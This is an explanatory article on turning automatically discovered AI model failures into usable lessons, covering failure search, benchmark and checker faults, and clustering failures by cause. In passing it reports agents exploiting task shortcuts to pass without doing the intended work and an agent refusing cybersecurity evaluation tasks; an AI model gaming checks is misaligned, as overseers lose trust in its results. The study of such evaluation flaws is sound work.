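# Turning automatically discovered model failures into lessons humans understand

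## What a search for failures produces and what a lesson adds

Automated failure discovery uses software to find inputs on which an artificial intelligence (AI) model gives wrong answers. Much of the current work concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers usually measure both with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known solutions. A benchmark score shows how often a model fails, while a search program writes new tasks, concentrating on the areas where the model has already gone wrong. The search produces a list of mistakes, often hundreds or thousands long, that few people can do much with. They can use a lesson, which is a short statement of what goes wrong and when, with enough evidence for someone to check it and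 act on it.

### How a search works

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe one such search in *PROBELLM*. Their program, ProbeLLM, tests a target model, starting from questions that the researchers took from existing benchmarks on general knowledge, language understanding, common sense, programming and popular misconceptions. A second language model, the generator, writes a new question and works out the correct answer, called the reference. It can search the web and run Python code to do this, so the reference does not depend only on the generator's memory. The target model then answers the question, and a checker, which decides whether an output counts as a success or a failure, compares the answer with the reference. If the two disagree, ProbeLLM stores the question as a failure.

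The budget is limited, so the program also has to choose where to look next, which it does in two modes. In "Macro" mode, it groups the questions so far by similarity, picks a typical question from each group, and asks the generator for a question on a different topic. This turns up new areas of weakness. In "Micro" mode, the generator takes one earlier question and changes a detail, such as a name or an attribute, but keeps the topic. This helps show whether a failure was a one-off or comes back when the details change.

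To divide the budget, ProbeLLM uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. Every tested question is a point in a tree, and the questions that grew out of it branch off below. At each fork the program follows the branch with the highest score:

score = E / N + β √(log P / N)

Here N is the number of questions the search has already tested on the branch, E is the number of those the target model got wrong, and P is the total number tested on all branches of the fork. The constant β sets the weight of exploration. The first term is the branch's failure rate so far, and the second is large for branches the search has barely tried.

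As an invented example with β set to 1, suppose branch A has produced 6 failures in 10 questions and branch B has produced 1 in 2. A scores 1.10 and B scores 1.61, so the search takes its next question from B, although A has the higher failure rate. If the target model answers that question and one more from B correctly, B drops to 1.06, A rises to 1.11, and the search returns to A. The search uses the same rule to choose between Macro and Micro at the top of the tree.

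A full run uses 500 questions per target model, 100 for each of five benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, a small open model from 2024, got between 71% and 90% of them wrong, depending on the benchmark. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, still failed on an average of 29% across four of the benchmarks. These rates show that the search finds failures quickly, but they are a poor guide to everyday use because the search deliberately goes back to places where the model has failed before.

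### Why reading is the bottleneck

With GPT-5.2 as the generator, Huang and colleagues put the average cost at between $0.048 and $0.097 per test case, depending on the benchmark and search mode. This includes tests the model passes. A run of 500 tests would cost less than $50, and at a failure rate of 29%, each failure found would cost at most about 33 cents.

Reading takes far more work, at least for agent runs. Three experts hired for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) read 289 records of runs by groups of cooperating agents and marked the steps that caused the failure. Each expert took about 31 minutes on the longer runs, which averaged 33 steps, and about 14 minutes on the shorter ones, which averaged 8. In total the three spent about 346 hours. These times compare only loosely with ProbeLLM, because its tests are single questions,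 which are quicker to read than agent runs, and because the experts also had to write down a reason and a better action for every step they faulted. But ordinary conversations can be slow to review too. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which draws on a manual review of chatbot transcripts, reports that reviewing a single transcript thoroughly can take extensive research and is often feasible only with AI assistance.

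Evaluations of AI agents can produce far more transcripts than a team can read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a study of agents on 71 cybersecurity tasks that produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel. The institute usually reports pass rates, but it turned to the transcripts because a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and several others often gave up on difficult tasks. Both behaviours lower the pass rate, but a refusal doesn't show whether the agent could have done the task.

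*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to agents and gives a simpler case. An agent was supposed to deliver a report, but the file is missing. The computation may have been too difficult, the agent may have finished it but stopped before saving the result, or it may have tried to save the result and the write failed. A checker records the same failure in all three cases, but each needs a different correction. Across 22 combinations of model and supporting software, ProbeAgent built 347 test environments and collected 1,244 explained failures, which it condensed into 536 descriptions of what went wrong. If each failure had come from a separate run, one expert working at the pace that In and colleagues measured would have needed between 290 and 640 hours to read them. The descriptions are much quicker to read, but 536 is still a long list, averaging little more than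 two failures per entry, and someone has to decide which entries matter.

### Failure cases, failure modes and slices

A failure case is one input or task on which a checker judged the model's output wrong. A failure mode is a recurring pattern of failure cases that share an error mechanism. Cases on the same topic can fail for unrelated reasons, so a shared topic is not enough to make a failure mode. For example, one of ProbeLLM's questions asked for a library database design in which changing one fact would never leave two records in conflict. The target model correctly set up a separate table for authors but also stored the author's name in the table of books, so correcting a name would mean correcting it twice. That answer is a failure case on the topic of database design. The failure mode is closer to "announces a design that avoids duplicate data, then duplicates the data anyway". A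 description is a sentence like this, which states what the cases in a failure mode have in common.

Older research, much of it on image classifiers, worked with a different unit, the slice. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a slice as a group of examples that share an attribute. In its example, models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had in part learned to detect chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, so they often missed collapsed lungs in the slice of patients without a drain. A useful slice must be coherent, meaning that a person can recognise the concept behind it, and the model must do badly on it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) defines doing badly as having lower accuracy on the slice than on the whole dataset.

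A slice contains both right and wrong answers, unlike a failure mode, which contains only failures. Low accuracy on a slice shows where a model fails, but not whether the slice holds one failure mode or several.

Embeddings are one of two tools used at almost every stage of the work. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image. Similar items have embeddings that lie close together, so a program can sort thousands of failures by similarity. What counts as similar depends on the embedding model's training. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that a model trained to place paraphrases close together may place a question far from its correct answer.

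An LLM judge is a language model that grades, matches or compares outputs or descriptions in place of a person. Judges make systematic errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Repeating the test may not expose this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covered 21 judge models and 541,000 judgments, found that judges with highly consistent verdicts often strongly favor one position. ProbeLLM's checker is also an LLM judge, but its task is easier because it compares an answer with a reference instead of picking the better of two answers.

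### Measuring what a description captures

Some descriptions are worth more than others, and two simple numbers help to tell which. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, call them coverage and error ratio. Take any description and collect all the tests that fit it, including those the model passed. Let w be the number of wrong answers among them, r the number of right answers among them, and W the number of wrong answers in the whole test set. Then

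coverage = w / W

error ratio = w / r

Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall under the description. The error ratio shows how well the description separates failures from successes. A ratio of 1 means the model fails on half of the matching cases, and a ratio of 0.5 means it fails on a third, though the ratio is easy to mistake for a percentage.

In an invented example, a shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The developers run 1,000 test requests, and the agent mishandles 200 of them. Eighty of the 1,000 requests involve a purchase in a foreign currency, and the agent gets 60 of those wrong and 20 right. The description "requests that involve a foreign currency" has a coverage of 60/200 = 0.30 and an error ratio of 60/20 = 3. These requests make up 8% of the total but account for 30% of the errors.

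Now suppose that someone reads through the failures and proposes "complex requests" instead. Most refund requests have some complication, so 700 of the 1,000 tests fit, and the agent fails on 160 of them. Coverage rises to 0.80, but the error ratio is 160/540, or about 0.30, compared with 0.25 for all 1,000 requests. Knowing that a request is complex therefore barely helps a person predict whether the agent will get it wrong.

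| Description (invented refund agent) | Tests that fit | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involves a foreign currency | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Complex request | 700 | 160 | 540 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Any refund request | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Matches one failed request exactly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | no finite value |

Stringham and colleagues give "complex problem solving" as an example of a description that covers many errors but is too broad to act on. The last row of the table shows the opposite fault, a description that fits only a single failure. Every case it fits is a failure, but it is almost useless, so judging a description takes both numbers.

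The right thresholds depend on the setting. The researchers required an error ratio of at least 0.5 for their own analysis, but they note that a ratio of 0.33, or one error in four, could be worth a warning in medical diagnosis. They add that a low threshold may be necessary to catch the rare failures of a model that is usually right.

Failures in real data are harder to explain than the refund agent's. The same researchers took 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with the skill it requires, and looked for skills that reached the 0.5 threshold. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an early chatbot model, they found five, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, they found one, which covered 11.2%. A sound lesson can therefore leave most of a model's mistakes unexplained. The remaining errors may follow patterns that the skill labels do not capture, or no pattern at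 all.

Both numbers also depend on how the tests were generated. If the developers of the refund agent had used an adaptive search like ProbeLLM, and an early failure had involved a foreign currency, the search would have generated many more foreign-currency requests. Coverage would then partly reflect where the search had concentrated its tests. To estimate how much a failure matters in practice, the developers would need a sample of requests that resembles what customers send.

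### Developers and users

Developers need to know whether to change the model, its instructions or the software around it. The foreign-currency description gives the invented shop's developers a place to start, but the 60 failures could have several causes. The agent may have applied today's exchange rate in some cases, when the shop's policy requires the rate from the day of purchase, and skipped the conversion in others. Developers who know only the slice would have to guess the cause of each failure.

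Users can decide when to rely on the model and when to do the work themselves or ask someone else, but they cannot repair it. To decide, they need to recognise the conditions under which the model tends to fail before they see its answer. Stringham and colleagues describe how a failure pattern becomes a guideline such as "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable". In a small user study, most participants predicted the model's mistakes better after being taught this way.

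The error ratio also determines how many correct answers users give up for each error they can prevent. If the invented shop's staff take over every foreign-currency request, they handle 80 requests, prevent up to 60 errors and give up 20 correct answers from the agent. Taking over every complex request would prevent up to 160 errors, but it would give up 540 correct answers and leave the agent with less than a third of the work.

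Turning the 200 failures into a sentence that either group can use takes several steps, usually in this order. The developers first discard the cases in which the test or the checker was at fault. They group the rest by cause, describe each group in words or as a rule that a program can apply, and test the description on cases they didn't use to write it. Then they look for the cause in the record of what the agent did, in its training, or inside the model. Once they know the cause, they can choose a repair or tell users what to watch for.

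## Checking that the failures are real

A failure case means that a checker rejected a model's output, but sometimes the output was correct. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, look for faults in a task's instructions, environment and evaluation. For example, the instructions may require sorted records without specifying the order, while the test accepts only one order. The environment, meaning the files, programs, network connection and anything else the agent has to work with, may lack a tool that the task requires. In the evaluation, the reference answer may be wrong, or the checker may reject good answers because of a missing line break.

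Faults in benchmark tasks are common. Wang and colleagues had an AI auditor read 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported a major fault, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. These figures are rough because the auditor makes mistakes. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the maintainers had independently repaired 21 problems. The auditor found 14 of them, and 58.3% of its findings matched a repair. Some of its other findings were real faults that the maintainers had missed.

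In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs scored as failures on five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it. In another 4.7%, the task itself was broken, as when an agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

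False failures can do disproportionate damage because a faulty checker makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the refund shop's reference answers use today's exchange rate instead of the rate from the day of purchase. Every correct conversion then counts as a failure. Because these cases resemble each other, a program would group them together, and the developers would try to fix an agent that had followed the policy.

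### ProbeAgent's admission test

ProbeAgent, the system that searches for agent failures, works in three stages. First, it builds tests, runs the agent on them and explains the failures. It then builds sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger and change everything else, to see whether the error comes back. Finally, it groups failures that share a cause and describes each group. The checks on the tests themselves happen in the first stage.

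The search starts from 14 benchmark tasks that the target agent has already failed once. A language model, the builder, receives the instructions, files and checker of one task and writes a new version. It may change the setting, but it has to keep the question and the required outcome. The builder has five rounds or 30 minutes to produce a version that meets this condition:

admitted = executed × read × reviewed

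Each factor is 1 if the candidate passes that check and 0 otherwise, so failing any one check excludes the candidate.

For the execution check, ProbeAgent tests the reference solution, which must pass, and then a run that does nothing, which must fail. The first test shows that a solution exists, and the second shows that the checker does not pass every attempt. ProbeAgent then reads the checker's source code to catch conditions that are hidden or depend on something outside the test. Last, a separate reviewer, also a language model, compares the instructions with the implementation. It looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions, and must give evidence for what it reports. It cannot repair anything, so a rejected candidate goes back to the builder.

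Over 1,451 build rounds, Huang and colleagues counted 349 rejections by the execution check and 638 more by the reviewer. They recorded no separate rejections from the source reading. At most 1,102 candidates reached the reviewer, so it rejected at least 58% of those it reviewed. The table lists the reviewer's main findings and how each fault would probably have affected the results. More than one finding can apply to the same round.

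| Reviewer's finding | Build rounds | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut earns a pass without the intended work | 565 | Hides real failures |
| The checker does not evaluate the requested outcome | 323 | Hides real failures or creates false ones |
| The checker imposes an unstated requirement | 255 | Creates false failures |
| The instructions omit a rule that the agent needs | 220 | Creates false failures |
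| No agent can follow the instructions as written | 92 | Creates false failures |
| The environment leaks its solution | 51 | Hides real failures |

The most common fault therefore makes an agent look better than it is. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of three benchmarks for simulated robots, reports a similar split among 49 tasks with defective checkers. Unstated requirements produced false failures. Only checkers that read an indirect signal instead of the physical state of the scene produced both false successes and false failures.

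### What running a test cannot show

The execution check covers one run that does everything right and one that does nothing. Most agents fall between the two, so a faulty test can pass the check. In an invented example, the refund shop's checker looks for a file containing the word "approved" and the amount "40.00". The reference solution writes that file and passes, and a run that does nothing fails. But an agent that approves every request without reading the policy would also pass, and one that handled the refund correctly but wrote "40" would fail, although the instructions said nothing about decimals.

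*TestPrism* (2026), which evaluates software tests written by language models, describes the same weakness in real tests. Some test suites failed on the original program and passed on the reference repair, as they should, but also accepted an incorrect repair. The researchers discovered this only when they tried more incorrect repairs. Adding a few deliberately wrong solutions to the execution check would expose some of these faulty test suites.

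An error in the reference solution is harder to catch. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), AI agents wrote checkers using both a written specification and a reference program. When the reference violated the specification, the agents' checkers rejected a correct program on 12% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the agent. The agents tended to fit their checkers to the reference rather than the specification. If a checker and a reference solution share an error, they agree, so the execution check passes.

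Huang and colleagues also describe a builder that turned a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines into an unrelated code-editing task. If the checker and reference had matched the new task, the test could have run without errors, so someone has to compare it with the original question to notice the problem. ProbeAgent's reviewer does this kind of comparison, but it runs on the same model as the builder, GPT-5.6-sol, so it may misread the question in the same way and miss the problem.

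### Faults that remain

Some bad tests still get through. Huang and colleagues checked a random sample of 20 ProbeAgent environments by hand and found one with a wrong expected value and five others with an ambiguous output format, such as a checker that required particular spacing the instructions did not mention. These six are 30% of the sample, but with only 20 environments the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

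A separate classification of 940 failures looks more reassuring, attributing 95.0% to the agent's work on the task, 3.1% to the supporting software and 1.9% to formatting. The two results are compatible, since an agent can make a genuine mistake in an environment with an ambiguous format. But the classification had no category for wrong reference answers, so the 95.0% may include some failures caused by them.

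ProbeLLM's tests are single questions, so fewer things can go wrong with them. Five annotators with a computer science background reviewed a sample of the questions, along with the reference answers and the evidence for them. Huang and colleagues report that, on average, the annotators judged 93.6% of the questions answerable, 96.4% unambiguous, and 93.6% of the reference answers correct. The annotators agreed with all of the checker's verdicts. Huang and colleagues don't give the sample size, so it is hard to know how precise these results are.

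Even a few wrong references matter when the model is strong, because genuine failures become rarer as models improve while the number of wrong references stays the same. If 6.4% of the references were wrong and each produced a failure, they would account for about 8% of the failures of Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, which failed on 80% of its questions on average, and about 22% of the failures of GPT-5.2, which failed on 29%.

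### Missing tools in InterCode

A fault in the environment can look just like a lack of skill. InterCode is a set of security exercises in which an agent must find a text string hidden in a file system. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved an average of 68.6% of 79 tasks over five runs each. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined why it failed the rest in *Introducing Docent*. Docent, built by the research lab Transluce, uses language models to summarise, search and group traces, the records of what an agent did and saw.

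The researchers first used Docent to group the reasons why the agent got stuck. Many involved missing programs, so they then used it to group the programs that the agent had tried to call. They installed 14 software packages, switched on network access and ran the tasks again. The solve rate rose to 78%, and about 30% of the failures disappeared with no change to the model. In a short summary, Transluce attributes the improvement to the packages alone, but the network access changed at the same time and at least one task needed it.

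That left 11 tasks that the agent never solved. Four were broken. Two had wrong reference answers, one because an internet address had changed owners since someone wrote the task. The other two required the agent to look at an image, which its software did not allow. Five of the remaining seven were real failures, which the agent solved after the researchers gave it a hint or edited its output, for example by pointing it to a file named "hidden". The researchers identified the broken tasks by hand and warn that Docent's summaries often contain false positives.

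Whether some failures count as real depends on what the test is for. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page that presents Transluce's work, describes a comparison in which GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench. The newer model scored lower because it timed out more often, in 49% of its runs against 29% for the older model. Developers whose users face a similar time limit should count those time-outs as failures, but other developers might not.

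### Why a search overstates failure

The number of failures an adaptive search finds depends on which inputs it tests as well as on the model. If 700 of a search's 1,000 tests involved foreign currencies, the invented refund agent would fail about 571 times instead of 200, even though it was no worse at any kind of request. Foreign currencies would then account for 92% of the failures, up from 30%.

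Group sizes have the same problem. When ProbeAgent meets a new kind of failure, it schedules three sibling tasks meant to provoke it again, so a group may be large because ProbeAgent kept testing for it. Totals for different agents aren't comparable either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 143 failures with one set of supporting software and 37 with another, but the two searches covered different tasks to different depths.

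For a fairer comparison, Huang and colleagues ran the agents on the same five environments and left out all sibling tasks. Over 18 trials each, the agents failed between 22.2% and 94.4% of the time. Even these rates do not estimate how often the agents fail in everyday use, because the researchers had picked environments that distinguished well between the agents.

Searching for failures also turns up a disproportionate share of broken tests. A model fails an unsolvable task every time, which makes ProbeLLM's search more likely to return to it. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) set out to collect hard tasks for agents. From a pool of 6,627, they kept the 1,311 on which three leading models passed at most a third of their trials. After an AI auditor screened these tasks, human reviewers still rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken.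 In InterCode, the four broken tasks were 5% of the total but 36% of those that the agent never solved.

### Reading a sample by hand

Reading a random sample of the failures can show whether the whole collection is sound. Dong and colleagues grouped their failed runs by benchmark and agent, then sampled at random from each group, recording the seed so that others could repeat the draw. The refund shop's developers could group their 200 failures by type of request and draw 50 in the same way. Taking the first 50 on the list would be worse, since they would mostly reflect where the search began.

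The readers need the instructions, the full trace, the reference answer and the checker's code. They ask whether a careful person would also reject the result, and label each case a genuine failure, a checker error, a broken task or unclear. Two people should label every case independently, because readers differ. Dong and colleagues had two groups of people and two LLM judges review the same 104 runs, including every run on which the judges disagreed. The share of verdicts they called wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Reading 50 traces twice would take 23 to 52 hours at the 14 to 31 minutes per trace that In and colleagues measured.

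*Good Benchmarks* (2026) lists signs that a task deserves a closer look, such as several agents giving the same wrong answer, or a pass rate that jumps when someone installs a library in advance. The developers should read those cases too, but keep them out of the random sample because they would inflate the estimate.

If none of the 50 cases is false, the overall share of false failures is probably below about 7%. If five are false, the estimate is 10%, with a plausible range from 4% to 21%. No single threshold suits every project, but the developers should choose one before they start reading. A sensible rule is to stop if more than one in ten of the sampled failures is false, or if two of them have the same fault. If two of the 50 share a fault, about eight of the full 200 probably do, which is enough to form a convincing group. Deleting the two would leave the other six or so in place,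 so the developers have to repair the checker or the environment and rerun every test the fault affects, including those the agent passed. If many cases are unclear, the developers need better traces before they go on.

Repairing a flawed benchmark is sometimes not worth the effort. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed fixes to 22 tasks, but Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped using the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified for its internal evaluations after finding unreliable grading.

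## Grouping failures that share a cause

Once the developers have removed the false failures, they can sort the rest into groups. A useful group contains failures that one repair would prevent, so its members need to share a cause and not just a topic.

Suppose the invented refund agent mishandled three customers' returns. It converted the price of a coat bought in euros at today's exchange rate instead of the rate from the day of purchase. It refunded a kettle, also bought in euros, without converting the price at all. It refunded a lamp bought in the shop's own currency at today's sale price instead of the price the customer had paid. The coat and kettle errors both involve currency conversion, but the coat and lamp errors share a mistake, because both times the agent used a current value where the policy required the one from the day of purchase. A program could group the coat with either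 the kettle or the lamp, depending largely on what it compares.

### What the program compares

Inputs are the easiest thing to compare. A program computes an embedding of each failed request and groups nearby embeddings. The coat and kettle requests would probably be grouped together because both mention euros. Huang and colleagues decided against this method for ProbeLLM because groups based on the question alone tend to follow the topic and mix different kinds of error.

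Methods that also take the error into account go back to research on classifiers, which are models that choose an answer from a fixed list. Domino, the slice-finding program by Eyuboglu and colleagues, works on photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It uses three facts about each example: the embedding of the input, the correct label and the model's prediction. It assumes that every example belongs to one of several hidden slices, and that each slice has its own typical embedding, mix of labels and mix of predictions. The likelihood of one example is then

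likelihood = sum over all slices j of P(j) × P(embedding | j) × [P(label | j) × P(prediction | j)]^γ

Here P(j) is the share of examples in slice j, and the other terms give the probability of the example's embedding, label and prediction in that slice. Domino searches for the slices that make the whole dataset most likely. It estimates which slice each example probably belongs to, updates each slice's typical values, and repeats both steps.

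The exponent γ sets how much the error counts. At zero, Domino uses only the embedding and groups the X-rays by appearance. At a high value, it mostly groups them by type of error, for example putting all the missed collapsed lungs together whatever the images look like. A value in between favours slices of X-rays that look alike and on which the model makes the same kind of error.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases in which they knew which slice the model did badly on. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photograph cases where the slice was rare in the training data or had many wrong labels, an average of 6.4 of Domino's ten top-ranked examples belonged to the slice, about twice as many as with the next-best method.

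Domino lost this lead on slices where the model had learned a misleading correlation, such as the one between collapsed lungs and chest drains. A much simpler method, which sorts examples only by correct label and prediction, beat it there. A plausible reason is that a model relying on such a correlation tends to make one type of error on the slice, so sorting by error type already finds much of the slice.

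Domino's formula needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a chatbot doesn't have. ProbeLLM therefore puts the error into words. GPT-5.2 compares the target model's answer with the reference and describes the mismatch, and ProbeLLM embeds the question and this description together:

z(x) = emb(x ‖ error(x))

The symbol ‖ means that ProbeLLM joins the two texts. Huang and colleagues call the result a failure-aware embedding. ProbeLLM has no equivalent of γ to control how much the question counts compared with the error, and some groups still form around a topic. One of the groups for GPT-5.2 centres on "Hyperfine Splitting in EPR Spectroscopy", a subject in physical chemistry. The name identifies the topic of the questions but not what the model did wrong. The Micro mode of ProbeLLM's search may add to the problem because it produces many variations of one question on the same topic.

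ProbeAgent goes further and leaves the full task out of the comparison. For each failure, a language model has already read the trace and written an explanation. ProbeAgent combines a summary of the failure, its cause, the action that would have corrected it, the condition that triggered it and the stage of the task where it happened into one text, then embeds it. The coat and the lamp have a good chance of being grouped together, since both explanations would mention a current value and the day of purchase.

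All these texts describe an agent failing at a task, so their embeddings start out very similar. To bring out the differences, Huang and colleagues subtract the average embedding of all failures from each one and scale the result to length 1:

ψ(r) = (φ(r) − average φ) / ‖φ(r) − average φ‖

similarity(r, r′) = ψ(r) · ψ(r′)

Here φ(r) is the original embedding of failure r, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A similarity of 1 means that two failures differ from the average in the same direction. The researchers tried this on 12 failures that they had sorted by hand into three failure modes. Before the subtraction, the average similarity was 0.704 within a mode and 0.656 between modes, and the subtraction widened this gap from 0.048 to 0.162. Twelve failures are very few, but the correction takes little computation and the reasoning behind it is sound.

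### Grouping depends on the explanations

A program that groups failures by comparing their explanations will put a failure in the wrong group if its explanation is wrong. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) measured how often a language model's explanations might be wrong. They explained by hand 297 failed outputs from 12 datasets, including translation, school mathematics and question answering, and then asked language models to explain the same failures. GPT-4o's explanation matched the human one in 66.3% of cases.

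Some of the mistakes would produce convincing but misleading groups. In one case, the checker searched for a name in Russian, but the model had given the correct name in English. GPT-4o's explanation was that the answer contained extra information, which cannot be the reason because extra text does not stop a checker from finding a name. Such explanations could easily lead to a group called "adds unnecessary detail". In another case, the answer was cut off at the model's length limit, but GPT-4o's explanation was only that the answer was incomplete. This correctly describes the outcome but omits the length limit, which a developer would need to know about to fix the failure.

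ProbeAgent uses a much newer model, GPT-5.6-sol, to explain failures, and it probably makes fewer such mistakes. Even so, developers should check a sample of the explanations against the traces before grouping the failures.

### Dense regions and leftovers

Once developers have chosen what to compare, they need a way to group similar failures. ProbeLLM uses HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for regions where many points lie close together. The algorithm tries a range of density thresholds and keeps the groups that persist across much of that range. Developers don't have to choose the number of groups in advance. The algorithm labels points in sparse regions as noise instead of assigning them to a group.

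In a comparison of four target models, HDBSCAN produced between 10 and 19 groups per model, with an average of 11 to 14 failures in each, few enough to read in one sitting. But it left a large share of the failures ungrouped. Huang and colleagues report the share of cases not assigned to any group, which they call the noise rate, for five models. It ranged from 31.7% for Grok-4.1-fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

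For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a run of 500 questions produced roughly 293 failures, and the 11 groups contain about 149 of them. Even perfect descriptions of all 11 groups might therefore cover only about half of the failures, unless they also fit some of the ungrouped ones. Some ungrouped failures may be one-off mistakes. Others may belong to patterns that the search tested too rarely to form a dense region, so a developer should not assume that failures treated as noise are harmless.

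The groups also depend on the clustering settings, such as the minimum group size. Huang and colleagues repeated the clustering with 25 combinations of settings for four models. For every pair of failures grouped together under at least one combination, they counted how often the pair shared a group under the others. The average ranged from 55% to 82%, depending on the model. They consider this stable, and some separation is unavoidable because raising the minimum size dissolves small groups. Still, at 55%, nearly half of the settings would separate a typical pair or leave at least one of its failures ungrouped. Developers who use HDBSCAN would benefit from running it with several settings and giving more weight to groups that recur.

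### Links between pairs and the problem of chains

ProbeAgent compares pairs of failures instead of looking for dense regions, and it links two failures if it decides they share a mechanism. With 1,244 failures there are about 773,000 pairs, far too many for a language model to read, so ProbeAgent uses similarity to decide most of them.

ProbeAgent first gives an LLM judge a sample of failure pairs from across the full range of similarities. The judge compares their explanations, triggers and corrections to decide whether they share a mechanism. ProbeAgent then sets an upper threshold above which at least 90% of the sampled pairs share a mechanism, and a lower threshold below which at least 98% do not. It links all pairs above the upper threshold and none below the lower one. The judge decides whether to link the pairs in between, but only those in which one failure is among the other's 15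 nearest neighbours. For the 1,244 failures, this left the judge 8,655 pairs, about 1% of the total.

Linked failures form groups, and here a new problem appears. If the coat resembles the lamp, and the lamp resembles a failure in which the agent ignored a discount code, links could connect all three, although the coat and the discount code have little in common. A long chain can join dozens of unrelated failures in this way. ProbeAgent therefore checks every group as a whole:

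d_in − d_out ≥ μ

Here d_in is the average similarity between members of the group, and d_out is the highest similarity between any member and any failure outside it. The difference must reach a margin μ, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.02 for their main analysis. If a group fails the check, ProbeAgent removes its weakest links until it splits, then checks each part. A group with only one failure passes automatically.

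In an invented example, the coat and the lamp have a similarity of 0.70, the lamp and the discount code 0.66, and the coat and the discount code 0.20, for an average of 0.52. If a failure outside the group has a similarity of 0.55 to one of the three, the average minus that similarity is −0.03, and the group fails. ProbeAgent then cuts the weaker link, between the lamp and the discount code. The coat and the lamp stay together with a similarity of 0.70. The most similar failure outside the pair is now the discount code, at 0.66, so the difference is 0.04 and the pair passes. With a margin of 0.05, the pair would fail too, leaving three groups of one.

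The whole-group check matters a lot. Huang and colleagues tested several variants of ProbeAgent on 961 failures, this time with a margin of 0.05. They kept a quarter of the failures out of the grouping, then had a language model assign these to groups by reading the descriptions. They asked the judge whether each assigned failure shared a mechanism with the first member of its group. The held-out agreement is the share of assignments the judge confirmed.

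| ProbeAgent variant | Groups | Pairs for the judge | Held-out agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 505 | 7,449 | 91.8% |
| Without the whole-group check | 23 | 7,449 | 78.0% |
| 5 nearest neighbours instead of 15 | 506 | 2,614 | 93.3% |
| One similarity threshold, no judged pairs | 500 | 0 | 92.1% |

Without the check, 505 groups merged into 23, and one of them contained 650 of the 961 failures. Agreement fell by almost 14 points, and by almost 21 in a repeat of the evaluation. The other changes made little difference. The variant that linked every pair above a single threshold did as well as the full method without sending any pairs to the judge, so developers with a small budget could probably start with it.

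These percentages have two weaknesses. The same language model assigns the failures and judges the assignments, so it may mark its own mistakes as correct. The calculation also leaves out failures that match no description, so a program that splits one failure mode into ten tiny groups can still score well. Held-out agreement is good at detecting groups that are too broad but can miss groups that are too narrow.

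Small groups pass the whole-group check more easily. As a group grows, it has more members that might resemble some outsider, so d_out tends to rise, while the average similarity among its members usually falls. A real failure mode that appears in many different tasks could therefore fail the check just because its group is large.

### Letting a language model sort the failures

A language model can also do the sorting. Chirkova and colleagues have one read the explanations in turn and build a list of error types, starting from the first explanation. For each later explanation, the model decides whether it fits a type already on the list. If it does, the program adds one to that type's count. If not, the model adds a new type with a name and a short description. The finished list serves as a report, with a count for each type.

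Giving the model all the explanations in one prompt is simpler and works for small collections. To test both methods on larger ones, Chirkova and colleagues made artificial data by having GPT-4o reword a known set of issues many times. They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than by chance. With GPT-4o and a single prompt, the index fell from 1 for 100 explanations to 0.05 for 1,000. The one-by-one method did better, averaging 0.73 across the artificial datasets.

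On the real failures, however, the one-by-one method scored only 0.14 against a human grouping, and the single prompt scored 0.15. Wrong explanations account for part of the gap. On two sets of forum questions, where GPT-4o explained less than a third of the failures correctly, the index was 0.00. On pizza orders that the model had to turn into a structured form, GPT-4o explained 94.1% correctly and the index rose to 0.41. But on school mathematics, 88.2% of the explanations were correct and the index was only 0.04. People can group the same errors in several reasonable ways, so a low index does not always mean the grouping is bad.

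Older clustering algorithms did even worse. HDBSCAN scored 0.01 on the real failures, but this is weak evidence about ProbeLLM. The datasets averaged only 25 failures each, which is little data for a density-based algorithm, and the researchers used an embedding model from 2018.

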